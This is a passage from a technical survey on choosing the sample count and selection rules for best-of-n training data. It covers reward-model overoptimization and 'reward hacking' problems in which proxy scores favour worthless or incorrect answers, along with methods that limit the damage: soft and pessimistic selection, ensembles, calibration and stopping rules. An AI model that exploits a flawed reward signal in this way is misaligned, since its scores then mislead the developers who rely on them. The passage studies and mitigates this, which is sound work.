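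Their remedy is to pair the highest-scoring of all n answers with the lowest-scoring of a random five. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. With normally distributed scores it would average only about μ − 1.2σ, but the table suggests that this works too. With this rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a small drop for the instruction-tuned Llama between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, from the Skywork family, the Llama's results rose and then levelled off. Its scores on four academic benchmarks stayed above their starting values.

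Raising n from 5 to 400 brought a modest gain. With the highest-scoring of 400 answers as the winner and one near μ − 2σ as the loser, the Llama model reached 49.1%, almost four points more than with the researchers' own n = 5 data. They also quote results from the developers of SimPO, a variant of DPO, who had trained the same model with n = 5 and reached 48.2% with DPO and 53.7% with SimPO. That DPO run scored three points higher than the researchers' own at the same n, and switching to SimPO added another 5.5 points, more than the 395 extra answers per prompt had added.

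QRPO, a method from Matrenok and colleagues, doesn't require choosing a loser because it trains on single answers. It uses the n reference answers only to estimate each training answer's score percentile. A separate setting, β, controls how strongly it selects. Its target roughly resembles best-of-(1/β + 1), or best-of-11 at β = 0.1. Extra reference answers therefore make the percentiles more precise without making the target more extreme. When the training answers came from a stronger model, one to three reference answers per prompt were nearly enough. QRPO also showed less length bias than DPO and SimPO, which the researchers attribute to its use of the scores themselves, since converting scores to wins and losses discards the information that a win was narrow.

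### Pairs for training a reward model

Developers also use best-of-n to make training pairs for the reward model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse this use in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* and find that n has two opposing effects.

A larger n increases the differences between the scores a model learns for different answers. If the chosen answer is the best of n and the rejected one is a separate random sample, Bradley-Terry training leads to a score of ln n + (n − 1)·ln u, plus a constant for each prompt, where u is the answer's percentile as a fraction. Answers at the 80th and 60th percentiles then differ by 0.29 points at n = 2 and 4.3 points at n = 16, which correspond to a 57% and 99% probability of preferring the better one. Estimation error is less likely to reverse the order when the gap is wide, so a small dataset is more useful at larger n.

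But a larger n also makes comparisons between two weak answers rare. Both answers in a pair can come from the lower half of the model's output only if the whole pool does, which happens 25% of the time at n = 2, 6% at n = 4 and 0.0015% at n = 16. A reward model trained on best-of-16 pairs therefore learns a lot about what separates the top answers from the rest, but almost nothing about which of two mediocre answers is better.

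Pukdee and colleagues tested the trade-off with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to UltraFeedback prompts. They used a Skywork reward model as the true reward. In each pool of n answers, they paired the one it scored highest with a random answer from the same pool, which they labeled the loser. They then trained a simple reward model on these pairs and measured how often it agreed with the Skywork model on new ones. When there were few pairs, a larger n gave higher accuracy, but a smaller n caught up when there were many. Training on 8,192 pairs at n = 2 gave the same accuracy as training on 2,048 pairs at n = 16, but needed only 16,384 generated answers instead of 32,768.

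In a synthetic test, n = 2 overtook larger values once there were at least 8,192 pairs, and it led n = 8 by up to 10 percentage points at 131,072 pairs. No crossover occurred on the real data, where a large n wasted samples but did not lower accuracy.

The paper advises a larger n when preference labels are scarce and a smaller n when they are easy to get. The advice for scarce labels depends on how people do the labelling. The paper says that finding the best of n answers in a knockout tournament takes log₂ n comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs at n = 16 would need 30,720 human judgements, compared with 8,192 for the larger dataset at n = 2. A large n saves labelling only if people can pick the best of many answers at a glance, which the paper suggests is realistic for images.

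The Skywork model both chose the winners and defined true reward, so this experiment had no selection error. A large n was still harmful, even without a winner's curse. The result concerns a reward model's accuracy and applies to fine-tuning a language model only by analogy. Like the budget calculation above, it favours more prompts at a small n once generation is the largest part of the budget.

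### Published values

The table lists the values of n and temperature that developers and researchers give for training data, with any reason they offer.

| Source | Use | n | Temperature given with n | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat models | fine-tuning on winners | value used not stated; curves run to 100 | 1.2 to 1.3 best for one RLHF model | highest reward-model score |
| Lin and colleagues | repeated fine-tuning on winners | 32 | none | mostly follows the settings of RAFT, an earlier method |
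| Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch | BoNBoN | 8 | none | none |
| Xiao and colleagues | DPO pairs | 5 to 200, with one test at 400 | 0.8 | n varied as the experiment; set-up follows SimPO |
| Matrenok and colleagues | best-and-worst pairs | 6 | none | none |
| Pukdee and colleagues | pairs for reward models | 2 and 16 compared | none | n varied as the experiment |
| Lambert | general advice on fine-tuning on winners | 10 to 30 or more | 0.7 to 1.0 | too few answers make training biased or noisy |

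Lambert bases his range on what successful projects have used. The values of n are mostly lower for pairs than for winners alone. That makes sense, because the best and worst answers differ clearly even in a small pool, while getting a winner that is clearly better than ordinary output takes a larger n.

Some recent open projects pair answers from two models instead of selecting from a pool. According to Lambert, the preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, pair an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The two teams arrived at this pairing independently. The rationale is that the difference between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. This practice doesn't contradict the results of Xiao and colleagues, because the rejected answers are a far weaker model's ordinary answers, not the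 worst of several hundred.

Most of the values between 5 and 32 are well below the point where accuracy began to fall in tests of competent reward models on mathematics, which was seldom before n = 64. They are also close to the 9 to 22 samples, depending on the reward model, given by the earlier rule, which considers only compute and draws another sample only if it adds at least 0.02σ. But keeping n at or below 32 doesn't guarantee safety, because three of the 13 reward models in one test on short Python problems already made the selected answers worse at n = 2.

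None of the table's reasons is a measured turning point for the developer's own model and reward model. Most published turning points describe the selected answers rather than a model trained on them. Xiao and colleagues evaluated trained models at many values of n, and the best n depended more on how they chose the losing answer than on any decline in the winning answers.

A single value of n also understates the total selection when training has several rounds. Meta trained Llama 3 with several rounds of DPO, as Matrenok and colleagues note, and drew fresh answers from the latest model each time. If a developer fine-tunes on winners at n = 32 with an unchanged reward model, three rounds of perfect imitation would equal best-of-32,768 (32³), far beyond most of the turning points measured so far.

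## Selection rules that limit the damage from reward-model error

A developer can deal with overrated answers at the top of the reward model's ranking by lowering n, or by keeping the whole pool and changing how the winner is picked. Some rules select less aggressively, so the top-scoring answer doesn't always win, and this lowers the KL divergence from the reference policy. Others adjust the scores and then pick the highest as usual. These leave the divergence unchanged, since n determines it (3.17 nats for n = 64), but can still improve the selected answers.

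### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. The table shows this rule applied to the four answers to prompt 3 in Lambert's example.

| Score | Chance of selection, λ = 2 | λ = 10 | Ordinary best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42.7% | 87.4% | 100% |
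| 0.7 | 28.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 15.7% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Average score selected | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Ordinary best-of-n uses only the ranking, but the soft rule also uses the gaps between scores. If all four scores lay within 0.05 of each other, the rule with λ = 10 would pick the top answer at most about 1.6 times as often as the bottom one. The rule therefore favors high-scoring answers most strongly on prompts where the scores differ widely. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, so a reward model whose scores are ten times as large needs a λ one tenth the size.

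With λ fixed, adding candidates doesn't keep strengthening the selection. For scores between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues prove that

KL ≤ ln( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−λR)) ),

which never exceeds λR. With R = 1 and λ = 2, the limit is 1.66 nats at n = 16 and 1.90 at n = 64, and it stays below 2 however large the pool.

A poor choice of λ can still do as much harm as a poor choice of n. The earlier case, in which the reward model is perfect except that the top 1% of answers are worthless, shows this. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the pool is very large, the expected true reward is 0.81 at λ = 10, 0.59 at λ = 50 and 0.36 at λ = 100. Ordinary best-of-n gave almost the same rewards, 0.81 at n = 10 and 0.36 at n = 100.

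Aminian and colleagues also compare the regret of the two rules, measured against a policy that always gives the best possible answer. Let p be the chance that a single answer has the highest possible true reward, and q the chance that it has the highest possible proxy reward. For very large n, their bounds are

soft best-of-n: regret ≤ √ε_λ·(1/√p + 1/√q) + ln(1/p)/λ

ordinary best-of-n: regret ≤ √ε_∞·(1/√p + 1/√q).

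Here ε_λ is an average of the squared reward-model error that gives large errors more weight as λ rises. It equals the ordinary mean squared error at λ = 0 and the largest squared error when λ is infinite. Softening gives the smaller bound when replacing ε_∞ with ε_λ reduces the bound by more than the extra term, ln(1/p)/λ, adds to it. This favours softening when the reward model is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. If the reward model makes no errors, softening adds the extra term without reducing the error term, so ordinary best-of-n is better.

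The bounds are too loose for choosing λ. Suppose true quality is measured from 0 to 1, so regret can't exceed 1. If 0.1% of answers are worthless but get the highest reward-model scores, and 10% are truly the best, the bound on regret is about 35 for ordinary best-of-n. For the soft rule, the bound is lowest at λ ≈ 2, where it is still about 3.

In experiments, softer selection reduced the harm from reward-model error. Aminian and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter Olmo-2 model answer adversarial safety questions and used a language model to judge the answers. With the weaker of two reward models, quality fell at large n, and softening reduced the fall. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on a larger gold model's preferences and drew 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where quality under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, the soft rule with a well-chosen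 λ reached the peak and stayed there. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best λ was zero, which means no selection.

### Drawing n at random

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues propose, runs ordinary best-of-n with a different n each time: one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Averaging the density n·u^(n−1) over that distribution gives the selected answer's score percentile the density

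(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u − 1)).

Best-of-Poisson is very close to exponential tilting. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the exponentially tilted policy with the same average score. A developer can therefore use it to preview roughly what KL-regularized reinforcement learning would produce at a given strength, without training a model. Its practical advantage over ordinary best-of-n is small, because best-of-n already comes within a percentage point of the optimal win rate. The main advantage is that μ need not be a whole number, so setting μ = 0.5 gives an average of 1.5 samples per prompt.

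Best-of-Poisson offers no real protection against reward-model error. When the top-scoring 1% of responses are worthless, an average of 64 samples gives an expected true reward of 0.51, the same as best-of-64. In Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic test, true reward under Best-of-Poisson also rose and then fell as μ increased, so choosing μ takes as much care as choosing n.

### Pessimistic selection

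The pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues makes an answer's weight rise linearly with its score instead of exponentially. It works in three steps.

1. Find a threshold t such that the scores exceed t by β on average, counting zero for any score below t.
2. Give each candidate the weight (score − t)/β, or zero if its score is below t.
3. Go through the candidates, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

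For the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 with β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. The top two scores exceed it by 0.5 and 0.3, so the method aims to pick them 62.5% and 37.5% of the time and never picks the other two. At β = 0.05 the threshold rises to 0.7 and only the top score exceeds it, so the method picks that answer, as ordinary best-of-4 does.

The linear weights maximize the average score minus β times a χ² divergence penalty, which depends on the average squared ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. That ratio also limits how much selection can magnify reward-model error, which is why the method counts as pessimistic. No answer becomes more than about R/β + 1 times as likely as before. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 11, whether the pool holds 64 answers or 8,192.

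In the notation of their bound for best-of-n, where ε is the reward-model error and C the coverage coefficient, the pessimistic method guarantees, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The guarantee applies at any n well above R/β, and the best β is ε/√C. With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, the three terms add up to 0.95, no better than the 0.93 for plain best-of-n at its balancing n. At ε = 0.01, they add up to 0.09, compared with 0.20 for plain best-of-n. Ignoring the omitted constants, the theoretical advantage therefore appears only when the reward model is already accurate. A developer usually knows neither C nor ε and has to find β by experiment.

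Huang and colleagues also ran the pessimistic method in the Phi-3-Mini experiment described earlier, again with pools of 8,192 answers. These are the changes in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single answer, each with an uncertainty of about one point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Ordinary best-of-n | Pessimistic, best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
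| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The methods differed clearly only with the weakest reward model, where the pessimistic method prevented the loss but did no better than a single answer, within the uncertainty. On harder mathematics and multiple-choice questions, uncertainties of four to six points were too large to separate the methods. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but left n at 8,192. They advise tuning β and setting n by the compute budget, since accuracy at a fixed β hardly fell as n grew.

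Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adapt the degree of pessimism to each prompt. Their weights follow the formula

(1 + (α − 1)x)^(1/(α − 1)),

where x is the score after scaling. As α approaches 1 this becomes e^x, as in soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 it is the linear 1 + x. An answer with x = 2 gets a weight of 7.4 in the exponential case, 4 at α = 1.5 and 3 in the linear case, compared with 1 for an answer with x = 0.

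The method chooses α by using the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails, to gauge how many candidates score near the maximum. If many do, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail, it moves towards linear weights, and if few do, towards exponential ones. A possible reason, based on their model of the scores, is that selection has little left to gain when most answers already score near the top, so the damage from errors matters more. "Heavy tail" has a different meaning here than in the earlier discussion of heavy-tailed errors.

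Hsu and colleagues report that their method gives better results than fixed rules, including best-of-n and the pessimistic method, on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference evaluations. But it uses only proxy scores, so it can fail to distinguish a prompt on which most answers deserve high scores from one on which the reward model overrates them all.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

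*From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward score for being unlike what the language model normally writes, then picks the answer with the highest result. The method trains a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using ordinary, unlabeled answers from the language model. The penalty is the predictor's squared error, which is low on familiar answers and high on unusual ones. Scoring a candidate takes a couple of extra network passes, which can run in parallel with the reward model.

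The experiment used a predictor trained only on GSM8K problems and the OASST reward model whose accuracy fell steeply in the earlier results. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
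| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and reduced the later fall. The paper's 15.5% gain is a relative figure that compares peak accuracy with the penalty to accuracy without it at n = 512. When both are measured at n = 512, the penalty's gain is 9.6 points. Accuracy with the penalty still fell by 1.5 points between its peak and n = 512.

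On the other two tasks, the penalty did better without the reward model, whose scores evidently made selection worse. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting, since a preference for typical answers also favours the usual format. The penalty moved the badly formatted wrong answer described earlier from first place out of 1,000 to 996th.

The method works across a range of penalty weights. On a scale where 0 means the reward model alone and 1 means the penalty alone, accuracy at n = 512 was 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. A randomly initialized network worked much less well as the predictor's target, reaching 74.9% at best. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse than a lightweight one because it could reproduce the representations of strange answers too.

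A penalty on unfamiliar answers can reject the rare correct answers that a large n is meant to find. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the one right answer in a pool of 64 may well be the least familiar. Fine-tuning on the most typical answers would also reduce the variety of the model's output, much as a low sampling temperature does.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Suppose three models give one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another answer 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.70 against 0.65. The worst-case rule compares the answers' lowest scores, 0.3 and 0.6, so it selects the second. The variance-penalized rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 1, the scores become 0.62 and 0.65, so this rule also selects the second answer.

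Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in an open version of the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues. Their ensembles had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In the main test, each reward model had 44 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model served as the gold standard. At n = 12,500, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Gold scores did not decline up to that n under the worst-case and variance-penalized rules, but they did under the plain mean when labels were noisy.

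Those percentages were measured at an n where single reward models could already have passed their peak, so they overstate what an ensemble would add at n = 16. The variance-penalized rule worked with most reasonable penalty weights, and going from four models to five made little difference.

Five reward models trained on the same data will share many errors, and neither rule penalizes a shared error because it causes no disagreement between the models. In the worked example, suppose half of each model's error variance is a common bias towards length and the other half is independent noise. Averaging five models raises ρ from 0.71 to 0.79, and no number of models could raise it above 0.82. Averaging also gives the length bias more influence over which answer is selected, because it reduces the noise but not the bias. At n = 16, the average length of the selected answer grows from 253 words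 to 259.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, derive a similar ceiling for correlated models and test a more flexible ensemble. They scored candidates by their average log-probability per token under each of four small language models, and fitted the models' weights on 200 GSM8K problems with known answers. When Qwen2-1.5B wrote the candidates, the fitted ensemble averaged 66.0% accuracy over pools of 20 to 200 candidates, compared with 63.2% for ordinary best-of-n with the best single scorer. Equal weights reached only 56.0%, so adding weak scorers with equal weight can do worse than choosing one good scorer. Most of the fitted weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the candidates itself, the fitted ensemble gained nothing over the best single scorer.

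### Regularized best-of-n

Jinnai and colleagues proposed regularized best-of-n in 2024. As Wang and colleagues describe it, one version adds a multiple of the language model's log-probability to the score, which favours answers the model was already likely to write. The main version favours candidates that resemble the others. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons per prompt at n = 16 and 2,016 at n = 64, and *From Curiosity to Caution* describes this as impractical even for moderate n.

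Each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability, so the log-probability version of the bonus favours short answers unless the developer averages it per token, as Wang and colleagues did on GSM8K. They also tested this kind of bonus on multiple-choice questions about images, using artificial reward models of varying accuracy. The best weight on the language model's own probabilities was close to zero when the reward model was very accurate, and larger when it was moderately accurate. A developer would therefore need a different weight for each reward model.

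### What each rule leaves to choose

| Rule | Setting to choose | Effect of raising n with that setting fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | λ | selection levels off |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ, which replaces n | does not apply |
| Pessimistic selection | β | selection levels off |
| Best-of-Tails | overall strength; the pool determines α | selection levels off |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | penalty weight | selection keeps strengthening; accuracy fell 1.5 points by n = 512 on GSM8K |
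| Worst-case ensemble | number of models | selection keeps strengthening; no decline up to n = 12,500 in one experiment |
| Variance-penalized ensemble | number of models and penalty weight | as for the worst-case ensemble |
| Regularized best-of-n | weight on typicality | selection keeps strengthening |

Soft best-of-n and pessimistic selection replace the choice of n with the choice of λ or β, which controls how hard the rule selects. Finding a good value takes the same evidence about true reward as choosing n. Sriraman and Block's variant similarly replaces n with M. These rules can be a poor choice for new training data. In the example where the top 1% is worthless, a huge pool with a well-chosen λ does no better than ordinary best-of-10. The softer rules make more sense when a developer already has a large pool, or wants weaker selection on prompts where the scores barely differ.

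Adjusting the scores can improve the ranking and so raise the peak itself. This is better supported for the penalty on GSM8K and for ensembles of small reward models than for anything resembling a current large reward model. The worst-case ensemble needs the least tuning, but it requires running several reward models on every candidate.

These experiments evaluated selected answers, not models fine-tuned on them. The closest test of training is Coste and colleagues' use of their ensembles for reinforcement learning. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

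## Calibrating n on held-out prompts

Setting n, λ or β well requires evidence about true reward, which a developer can collect on a few hundred prompts before generating the full training set. One pool of scored answers per prompt is enough to estimate how well best-of-n would perform at every n up to the size of the pool.

### The procedure

1. Set aside prompts that resemble the training prompts but were not used to train the reward model.
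2. Draw one large pool of N answers to each prompt, at the temperature and truncation settings planned for the training data.
3. Score every answer with the reward model and rank each pool by that score.
4. Score the answers again with a better judge, which can be people, a stronger model or a correctness check.
5. Estimate the average true reward of best-of-n for each n up to N, and plot it against n.
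6. Choose the smallest n whose true reward is close to the peak.

The last step favours a small n because these curves are often flat near the top, and a smaller n takes less compute and keeps the outputs closer to the base model's. "Close" can reasonably mean within one standard error of the peak. The developer should calculate that error from the difference in scores between the smaller n and the peak n on each prompt, since easy prompts get good answers at any n. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.025.

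### Estimating every n from one pool

WebGPT estimates best-of-n performance from a single pool of answers by averaging the judged score of the winner over every possible subset of n answers. OpenAI's post on best-of-n also explains this estimator. It makes better use of samples than drawing 64 answers, judging the winner and repeating, which takes 6,400 answers to one prompt to produce 100 judged winners.

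Number the answers from i = 1, which has the lowest reward-model score, to i = N, which has the highest. Answer i wins a subset only if the other n − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 ranked below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, that happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets. Therefore

estimated true reward at n = Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × (true reward of answer i), with i running from n to N.

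The estimate is unbiased because each subset is a valid run of best-of-n sampling. Suppose a pool has four answers. Ordered from the lowest reward-model score to the highest, their true rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6.

| Rank by reward model | True reward | Weight at n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
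| 3 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.6 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated true reward | | 0.55 | 0.683 | 0.675 | 0.6 |

The best choice here is n = 2. One pool of four answers is far too little data to separate 0.683 from 0.675, so a real calibration averages these estimates over all the held-out prompts. If several answers have the same reward-model score, Gui and colleagues replace each answer's true reward with the group's average true reward before applying the weights.

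In a pool of N answers, the top answer's weight is n/N. With a pool of 64, the estimate for n = 64 therefore depends on a single answer per prompt. With a pool of 256, that estimate is about as precise as the average of seven separate winners, if true reward varies only randomly among the top answers. Splitting the 256 answers into four groups of 64 would give only four winners.

Human judges don't need to read the whole pool. At n = 16, the winner comes from the top quarter of the ranking 99% of the time, so people could judge only the top 64 of 256 answers and lose almost nothing when n is 16 or more. A few randomly chosen answers would provide the baseline at n = 1.

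### Checking the choice on other prompts

The highest point on a noisy curve tends to overestimate the true value there, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. Gui and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing n on half of the prompts and measuring the result on the other half.

They tested this on the public dataset, which has 32 answers per prompt, for 65 combinations of reward model and task. If the four top-scoring answers in each pool were worse on average than the whole pool, they capped n at the value that worked best on one half of the prompts. Otherwise they left n at 32. Compared with always using n = 32, this raised accuracy on the other half by an average of 0.9 percentage points across all 65 combinations. Calibration of this kind seldom changes anything, but the average gain was 9.2 points on the six Python combinations where the top-scoring answers were worse than the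 pool.

The reward model's ranking accuracy within the pools was a simpler warning sign, and it identified the combinations that needed a cap almost as reliably as the quality of the top four answers did. Both measures need judged answers. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores did worse than chance.

Calibration can't establish how well an n larger than its pool will perform. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to some n, another curve exists that is almost identical over that range but falls at larger n. In the earlier example, the 0.1% of answers that are worthless but overrated would lower true reward by at most about 3% of its range at n = 32, so calibration with a pool of that size could easily miss them.

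### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that solves for the peak directly. It converts reward-model scores to percentiles and uses g(u), the average true reward at percentile u. Under best-of-n, percentile u has density n·u^(n−1), and the derivative of this density with respect to n is (1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1). That is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Raising n slightly from 16 therefore shifts probability from answers below the 94th percentile to answers above it. At the peak, this shift neither raises nor lowers true reward:

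∫ g(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

A computer solves this numerically and rounds the answer to a whole number. For the earlier curve g(u) = u − 0.6u², the solution is n ≈ 9.5, which agrees with n = 9 and n = 10 tying exactly.

HedgeTune needs the same judged answers as the subset estimator. It has little advantage for ordinary best-of-n, because a developer can easily calculate the estimate at every n. It helps more with a continuous setting such as μ in Best-of-Poisson. It can also tune λ in soft best-of-n, though Khalaf and colleagues report that this calculation can be numerically unstable. A zero derivative can mark a low point as well as a peak, and some curves have both despite the single-peak theorem, so plotting the whole curve too is safer.

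The synthetic test of HedgeTune on summaries varied the overrated share from the top 20% of answers down to the top 5% and measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true reward, for n up to 1,000. HedgeTune found the peak in each case. All the summaries answered one prompt, so the test confirms that HedgeTune can find the peak of a known curve, but not that the peak would be the same on new prompts.

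The curve varied considerably in the test with trained reward models. The same small model was trained on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 preference pairs, with either no wrong labels or 25% wrong labels, and each run was repeated with four random seeds. Overoptimization was more pronounced with wrong labels and with less data. With some reward models, answers got worse from the second sample onwards, so the best choice was n = 1. In a few runs, true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n. An n calibrated for one of these reward models could be badly wrong for another, even though they differed only in their training data.

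### Stopping without a judge

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no judged answers and sets n separately for each prompt. The rule applies their formula for n* during sampling, where n* is the point at which the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one.

After each new answer, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far. It treats the distribution with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers and the other as the scores of incorrect ones. If the distribution with the lower mean is wider, the rule calculates n* from the two means and spreads. It stops sampling once the number of answers reaches n* and returns the highest-scoring answer.

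The rule never stops before 32 answers, because the approximation behind n* is unreliable for small pools. In the earlier example, where n* was about 7, sampling would continue to 32.

Yano and colleagues tested the rule on their pools of 10,000 answers. The table gives accuracy with a planned n of 8,192. The middle columns cover only the problems they classified as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with stopping | Reward-hacking problems, no stopping | Reward-hacking problems, with stopping | Samples saved |
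|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The stopping rule saved a fifth to a third of the samples with almost no loss of overall accuracy. On the reward-hacking problems, it recovered only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost after n = 32, so it often stopped too late or not at all. On problems where accuracy keeps rising with n, stopping early can save compute but cannot improve accuracy.

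At the sizes developers use for training data, the rule has little effect. With a planned n of 64, it saved 5% to 9% of the samples and lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points. With a planned n of 32 or less, it never stops early.

It also depends on one fitted distribution matching the correct answers and the other matching the incorrect ones. Incorrect answers had the higher mean score in 11% of cases, but stopping could do harm only in the 1.4% of cases where correct answers also had the wider spread. Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only if the means are at least 1 point apart, which cuts the 1.4% to 0.4%. But reward models use different scales. For Llama-3-8B's answers to MATH problems, the average gap was 0.9 points under the RB2 model in the table and 7 under a Skywork model.

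The rule could also fail when the scores come from a single skewed distribution. If most scores are high and a long tail runs downwards, the best fit is a narrow upper distribution and a wide lower one, which is the pattern that allows stopping. The rule would then stop because of the shape of the scores, whether or not the low-scoring answers were wrong. Yano and colleagues leave such cases, and open-ended tasks with no correct answer, to future work.

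### Stopping when the best answer is good enough

Other rules vary n to save compute and treat the reward model's score as accurate. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) models sampling as a Pandora's box problem from economics, in which a searcher pays a fee to open each box and can stop at any time and keep the best prize found.

If the best answer so far is at percentile u (on a scale from 0 to 1), a new one beats it with probability 1 − u and then lands halfway between u and 1 on average, so the expected gain from one more sample is (1 − u)²/2. If a developer wants another sample only when it adds at least 0.001 to the expected percentile, sampling stops once an answer passes the 95.5th percentile. This takes about 22 draws on average, and the kept answer averages the 97.8th percentile. A fixed n would have to be about 44 to match that average.

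The rule saves half the samples by stopping early after a lucky draw rather than by identifying easy prompts. In practice nobody knows an answer's exact percentile, so the saving will be smaller.

Drawing answers one at a time is slow on hardware that can generate many at once. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, allow at most two batches. Their method estimates the percentile of the first batch's best answer using a formula fitted to other prompts, then decides whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it. If the best answer is at percentile u, a second batch of k answers adds on average

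k/(k + 1) − u + u^(k+1)/(k + 1).

A second batch of k = 16 samples raises the best response's percentile by 14 points on average if the first batch only reached the 80th percentile, but by 0.3 points if it reached the 98th. The method also avoids second batches when the server is slow, which matters for live chat but much less for generating training data. In simulations, it reached the same reward as a fixed n with less sampling and waiting time combined.

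Yano and colleagues compared their rule with five versions of the optimal-stopping rule. At budgets of up to 64 answers per problem, accuracy differed by less than half a point. At 1,024 answers, their rule reached 33.9%, while the optimal-stopping versions reached 31.5% to 32.2%, slightly below their own accuracy with fewer samples. One would expect this decline from a rule that depends on the score and not on whether the answers are better.

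A developer can test any stopping rule on the held-out pools by applying it to the answers in random order, as if they were being generated one at a time. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* did this with 960 answers per pool, reshuffled 100 times. Judging the answers the rule keeps would then show whether it increases true reward.

### Dividing a fixed budget among prompts

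Someone building a training set has all the prompts in advance, so they can draw fewer samples for some prompts and more for others. *AdaBoN* (2025) draws a small first batch for every prompt, uses the scores to estimate how much each prompt would gain from more samples, and divides the rest of the budget accordingly.

The normal model suggests that giving more samples to prompts with a wider spread of scores gains little unless prompts differ greatly. Suppose the scorer is perfect and two prompts have spreads of 1 and 0.25. Sampling 16 answers to each gives a total gain of 2.21. The best division of the same 32 answers, 24 and 8, gives 2.30, only 4% more. With a real reward model, a wide spread may also come from large scoring errors, and the extra samples would then go to the prompts with the least reliable scores. Jacobson and colleagues say they use percentiles because raw scores are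 not comparable across prompts.

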